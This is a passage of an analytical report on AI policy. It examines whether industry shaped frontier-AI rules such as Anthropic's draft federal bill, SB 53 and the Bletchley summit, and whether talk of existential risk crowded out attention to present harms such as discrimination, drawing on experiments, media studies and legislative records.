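Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on security, escaped models and the automation of AI research. There is also a case for involving a court, because a government that can halt a company's main product by order could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim notes that the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic. But the draft tells the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

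Anthropic's accounts of the draft suggest that both sides had a part in it. A spokesperson said it reflected proposals the company had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said on 7 December that some congressional offices had asked for legislative text, that his staff had gone beyond what they were supposed to do, and that he had not read the draft. He was speaking after weeks of criticism and had a reason to stress the requests. Even if his account is accurate, the requests explain why Anthropic wrote a draft but not why the draft included a broad override of state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

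### Which explanation fits which episode

Shared experts and convenience for officials explain more of the Bletchley summit's terminology than corporate pressure does. The companies' access still mattered because the government needed their cooperation.

The White House commitments came closer to being written jointly by the administration and the companies. The administration wanted quick promises that did not need Congress, and the companies could refuse anything they disliked. That bargain explains the commitments' narrow scope well enough that there is no need to assume a hidden campaign.

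Lobbying probably contributed to Newsom's veto of SB 1047, and opponents clearly helped to shrink SB 53, but they didn't need to control the vocabulary in either case. Wiener and his allies chose to regulate frontier models, started from company frameworks because these already existed, and then gave up some of the stricter duties. For SB 53, the evidence meets the first part of the test for capture, that industry changed the policy. Whether it meets the second part, that the change harmed the public, depends on whether a stronger bill could have become law.

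Federal preemption fits the capture explanation best. The companies and investors that disagree about safety rules mostly agree that national rules should replace at least some state ones, and several are spending money or drafting text to make that happen. But supporters in Congress have their own reasons to want a single standard, and no such law has passed, so there is no result yet to attribute to capture. If the next Congress overrides the state laws, the drafts and the requests that congressional offices sent to companies would be better evidence of who shaped the new law than the word "frontier" in its title.

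## Did talk of frontier and AGI risks crowd out other harms?

In an open letter to Rishi Sunak on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners criticised his choice of which dangers to discuss there and with whom. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes most of the letter. Three British groups organised it: Connected by Data, where Cantwell-Corn worked, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the American union federation AFL-CIO also signed.

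The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" that was too concerned with remote "existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival). They wanted ministers to deal with harms that people were already suffering. Employers were using algorithms to fire workers, and lenders were unfairly profiling applicants by identity or postcode. Governments were using biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing, and a few large companies were squeezing out artists and small businesses. They did not dismiss future risks, and argued that tackling present harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones.

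People who say that talk of catastrophe distracts from everyday harms may mean that the public worries less about those harms, that officials spend less time on them, or that legislators pass weaker laws against them. The evidence is mostly against the claim about the public. Evidence from Bletchley supports the claim about officials, but there is little sign so far that laws on frontier AI have displaced laws against everyday harms.

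Anyone making this charge also has to show that talk of these risks caused the effects they attribute to it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives the example of the investment boom, which some critics blame on talk of extinction. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rush to build more such systems then made people more afraid.

### What the public worries about

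The most direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone similar across groups.

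Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The stories about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, but did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm. In the third experiment, every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely.

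One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The third experiment, designed partly to replicate the first two, found no significant effect.

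These are large, careful experiments, but reading five headlines once is different from following the news for years. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about everything at once, whereas a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly says that the experiments weigh against simple distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Such a gap could exist even if nobody's private worries had changed.

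Campaigners have struggled to win support by talking about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages about AI on the public, argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

News coverage also gave everyday harms more space. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into more than one category.

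| Subject | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. The environment was the exception, since existential risk received almost four times as much coverage. An AI model sorted the articles, and its categories often differed from those chosen by human coders, so small differences in coverage mean little. The sample also lacks most articles behind paywalls. Even so, such errors are unlikely to explain the sevenfold gap between societal and existential risks.

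The same team looked more closely at American outlets in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). When covering the safety of AI systems, right-wing outlets tended to write about extinction or loss of control, while left-wing ones wrote about weak guardrails and unreliable software. Social, economic and environmental risks appeared in about 26% of right-wing outlets' articles, the lowest share, and in about 40% of centre-right outlets' articles, the highest. Right-wing coverage may therefore be closer to what the letter's signatories feared, although the study does not show that stories about extinction or loss of control displaced coverage of other risks.

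### What officials discussed

The letter's criticism of Bletchley itself was better supported. The Declaration's agenda covered only frontier risks. According to *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), nearly all the everyday issues it mentioned, such as bias and privacy, had already appeared in international agreements such as the OECD's AI principles. The Declaration mainly added the risks of "frontier" AI. A defender of the summit could reply that discrimination already had other forums and catastrophic risk had none. That is a good reason to hold a narrow meeting, but it does not answer the complaint about who attended. Kate Bell of the TUC said that unions and wider civil society had been "denied proper representation", while the companies that built the systems took part.

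A House of Lords committee took a similar view, *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports. It judged fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But the committee did not rule out a catastrophe, and its list of near-term dangers included cyberattacks, which are also central to frontier policy, so the two agendas overlap more than the dispute suggests.

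In the US Senate, talk of AI's benefits may have pushed present harms aside more than talk of extinction did. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, where the technology industry was heavily represented. Leach found three recurring ideas: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies had to stay ahead of foreign rivals. Sam Altman told senators that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not yet. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned of AI's dangers, estimated that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

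Leach argues that such promises made present harms seem worth accepting. The quotations support this, but Leach did not measure how much time each subject received. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, both current problems.

Counts of government documents give a less clear answer. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, which an AI model had sorted by 24 kinds of risk. The documents covered security, robustness and governance more than most social, economic and environmental risks. A panel of experts rated finance and healthcare as highly vulnerable, but the documents covered these sectors less than public administration and national security.

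This may not be crowding out, although it looks like it at first. Security and robustness matter as much for a hospital's scheduling software as for a frontier model. Dangers from interactions among many AI agents, a typical concern of frontier researchers, were among the least-covered risks. The collection also includes bills that never passed and leaves out most general laws, such as those against discrimination, which apply to AI without mentioning it. Hung and colleagues warn that low coverage does not prove weak protection.

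Classification errors also make these data less reliable for ranking risks. Preliminary results from the same project, in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, put "governance failure" among the most-covered risks in more than 950 documents, but MIT's *AI Governance Map* cautions that the result is unreliable because the AI model applied that category incorrectly.

State governments paid far more attention to everyday harms than to catastrophic ones. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read all 18 reports they could find from state committees on AI. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61% of the reports, compared with 13% for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. None discussed AI pursuing goals of its own, a subject that appeared in 48% of the research used for comparison. The reports may understate later interest in frontier risk, since most date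 from 2023 and 2024, before any state had passed a frontier law.

Benefits received more attention than either kind of harm. For each area, the researchers gave each report up to two points for how fully it discussed benefits and up to two for risks. On government services, the 18 reports scored a total of 30 out of 36 for benefits and 21 for risks. On agriculture, the reports mentioned no risks. Eleven of the committees had economic growth among their aims. State officials who neglected algorithmic discrimination were therefore more likely to be thinking about jobs and efficiency than about human extinction.

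### What legislators passed

The American record is mixed on whether frontier bills used up politicians' willingness to regulate AI. If they had, laws on everyday harms should have stalled as frontier laws advanced, but they did not consistently do so.

| Measure | Harm it addresses | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act | Discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | Signed in May 2024, then postponed and revised |
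| Illinois's Human Rights Act amendments | Discrimination at work | In force since January 2026 |
| Virginia's bill on high-risk AI | Discrimination in important decisions | Vetoed, March 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Signed in September 2025, after opponents won concessions |
| California's SB 243 | Harm from companion chatbots, especially to children | Signed, October 2025 |
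| California's AB 1064 | The same, with stricter limits for children | Vetoed, October 2025 |
| California's SB 7 | Firing and discipline by algorithm | Vetoed, October 2025 |

Colorado passed its AI act 16 months before California passed the first state law on frontier AI. As written in 2024, the act required companies that built or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but worried about its effect on innovation. The legislature delayed the act's start from February to June 2026 and later revised the act. In December 2025, President Trump also criticised it in an order against state AI rules, claiming it might force models to give false answers. Opponents weakened the act by objecting to its costs to business and to the idea of algorithmic discrimination, without invoking catastrophic risk.

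The California decisions are closer to a fair comparison because Governor Newsom made them all within about two weeks. He signed the frontier bill and vetoed the one on algorithmic management, objecting that it was too broad. That fits the claim that frontier risks crowded out other harms. But he also signed a law on children's chatbots, while vetoing a stricter one that he said could end up keeping minors off the products altogether. The year before, he had vetoed a stricter frontier bill, SB 1047. On both frontier AI and children's chatbots, he accepted lighter duties and rejected heavier ones.

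Europe provides better evidence of unequal treatment. The AI Act's duties for the most capable models began on schedule, but legislators postponed its duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027. A job applicant rejected by a biased program must therefore wait longer for the Act's protection than someone at risk from a model with "systemic risk". The Commission mainly blamed the delay on late technical standards that companies needed. The delay also followed pressure to reduce the burden on business, and there is no evidence that the rules on systemic risk caused the delay.

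A frontier law could still crowd out other laws directly, by preempting them. The June 2026 House draft would have barred states from requiring the maker of a small hiring model to test it for bias during development, and it would not have required that testing itself. Congress has not passed such a law, but if it did, the charge of crowding out would be literally correct.

### Should separate risks have separate laws?

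Maldonado argues in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, that a frontier law can reasonably leave out discrimination if another law covers it. She acknowledges that frontier laws do little for privacy or civil rights, but thinks legislators should keep them narrow. Frontier rules apply to how developers build a system, and separate rules against discrimination and surveillance would apply to how people use it. As examples of these separate rules, she cites Colorado's statute, the Illinois amendments and California's rules on automated decisions. The two sets of rules could refer to each other where they overlap.

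The centre belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders have included large technology companies. Those companies would benefit from a narrow frontier category because it would exempt most of their products from the strictest rules. The argument is still sound, because a test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon would not show whether it is biased against job applicants, and vice versa.

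In practice, the approach works only if both layers exist, and the table shows how easily the layer for everyday harms can fail. There is also a gap between the layers when a problem starts in development but the law applies only to use, as when an employer buys a biased hiring tool it cannot inspect.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, also wants separate laws, but its reason is that it thinks too few exist. In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, written for EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America, Williams and Winters (2025) blame the term "AI" itself, which is broader than "frontier". People apply it to chatbots, spam filters, licence-plate readers and programs that decide who gets public benefits. When a legislator proposes a rule for one of these, opponents can present it as a threat to all of them, and even to some future system that might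 cure cancer. "Every bill" then seems like "a referendum on technological progress", they argue, and companies benefit when nothing passes.

They compare this to writing one set of rules for children's bicycles and commercial airliners because both are vehicles. They would rather have legislators name a technology, a setting and a harm. Their examples include making it a crime to create or share nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, requiring developers to test decision systems for accuracy and bias before sale, and banning chatbots from conducting therapy.

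The proposed federal moratorium of 2025 illustrates their point. House Republicans wanted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and a single broad term would have threatened rules on deepfakes, hiring and powerful models. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. By EPIC's standard, "frontier model" is one of the better labels, because a statute can define which models it covers. "AGI" is much worse, because a company can invoke its promised benefits against almost any rule.

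### The opposite complaint

Since 2025, people worried about catastrophic risk have argued in turn that talk of opportunity, investment and sovereignty has crowded out safety.

Safety was the subject of the whole meeting at Bletchley, but at the Paris summit of February 2025 it shared one of five workstreams. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists these as public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and "trust, safety and security". France also announced more than €109 billion of investment at the summit, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) points to US Vice President JD Vance, who told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. But it finds an earlier sign of the shift at Seoul, where governments had added innovation to the agenda.

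Observers disagreed about whether this was a loss. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, accused the organisers of "boosterism" and of failing to reckon with AGI. eTrade for all, a development partnership led by the United Nations, called the move from speculative long-term risks towards immediate ones "a leap forward". The Indian magazine Down To Earth reported in *AI Action Summit* that discussion of risks had been sidelined, though AI's energy use did receive some attention.

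The Paris summit gave the letter's signatories part of what they had asked for, since work had its own place on the agenda and many more countries took part. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 continued in this direction, with themes that included skills, inclusion and access to computing as well as safe and trusted AI. Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review* describes a project by the initiative and an Indian law school to give academics and civil society more influence there. But neither summit created an enforceable right for workers fired by an algorithm.

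The complaint is accurate about the summits, where catastrophic risk lost its place at the head of the agenda, but it is hard to blame the vocabulary for that. A new American administration opposed much of its predecessor's safety policy, and France wanted investment whatever terms its officials used. The complaint does not fit the law, because catastrophic risk was gaining a place in statute at about the same time. California, New York and Illinois all enacted their frontier laws after the Paris summit, and the European Commission began enforcing its rules for the most capable models in August 2026.

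How much attention frontier and AGI risks deserve depends on how likely a catastrophe is. People still dispute that, and counting articles and agenda items cannot settle it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), for example, challenged two publications that had predicted the destruction or obsolescence of humanity within a decade. Someone who finds such predictions baseless will think any summit on them is a waste, while someone who finds them plausible will think one workstream in five is far too little.

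Some people who want the summits to focus on advanced AI again would also change who makes the decisions. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) suggests that a core group of leading AI nations could decide whom to invite, which might produce agreements faster. But the countries that joined in Paris would have less say, and unless the group admitted unions and campaigners, it would repeat the exclusion that the letter's signatories complained about in 2023.
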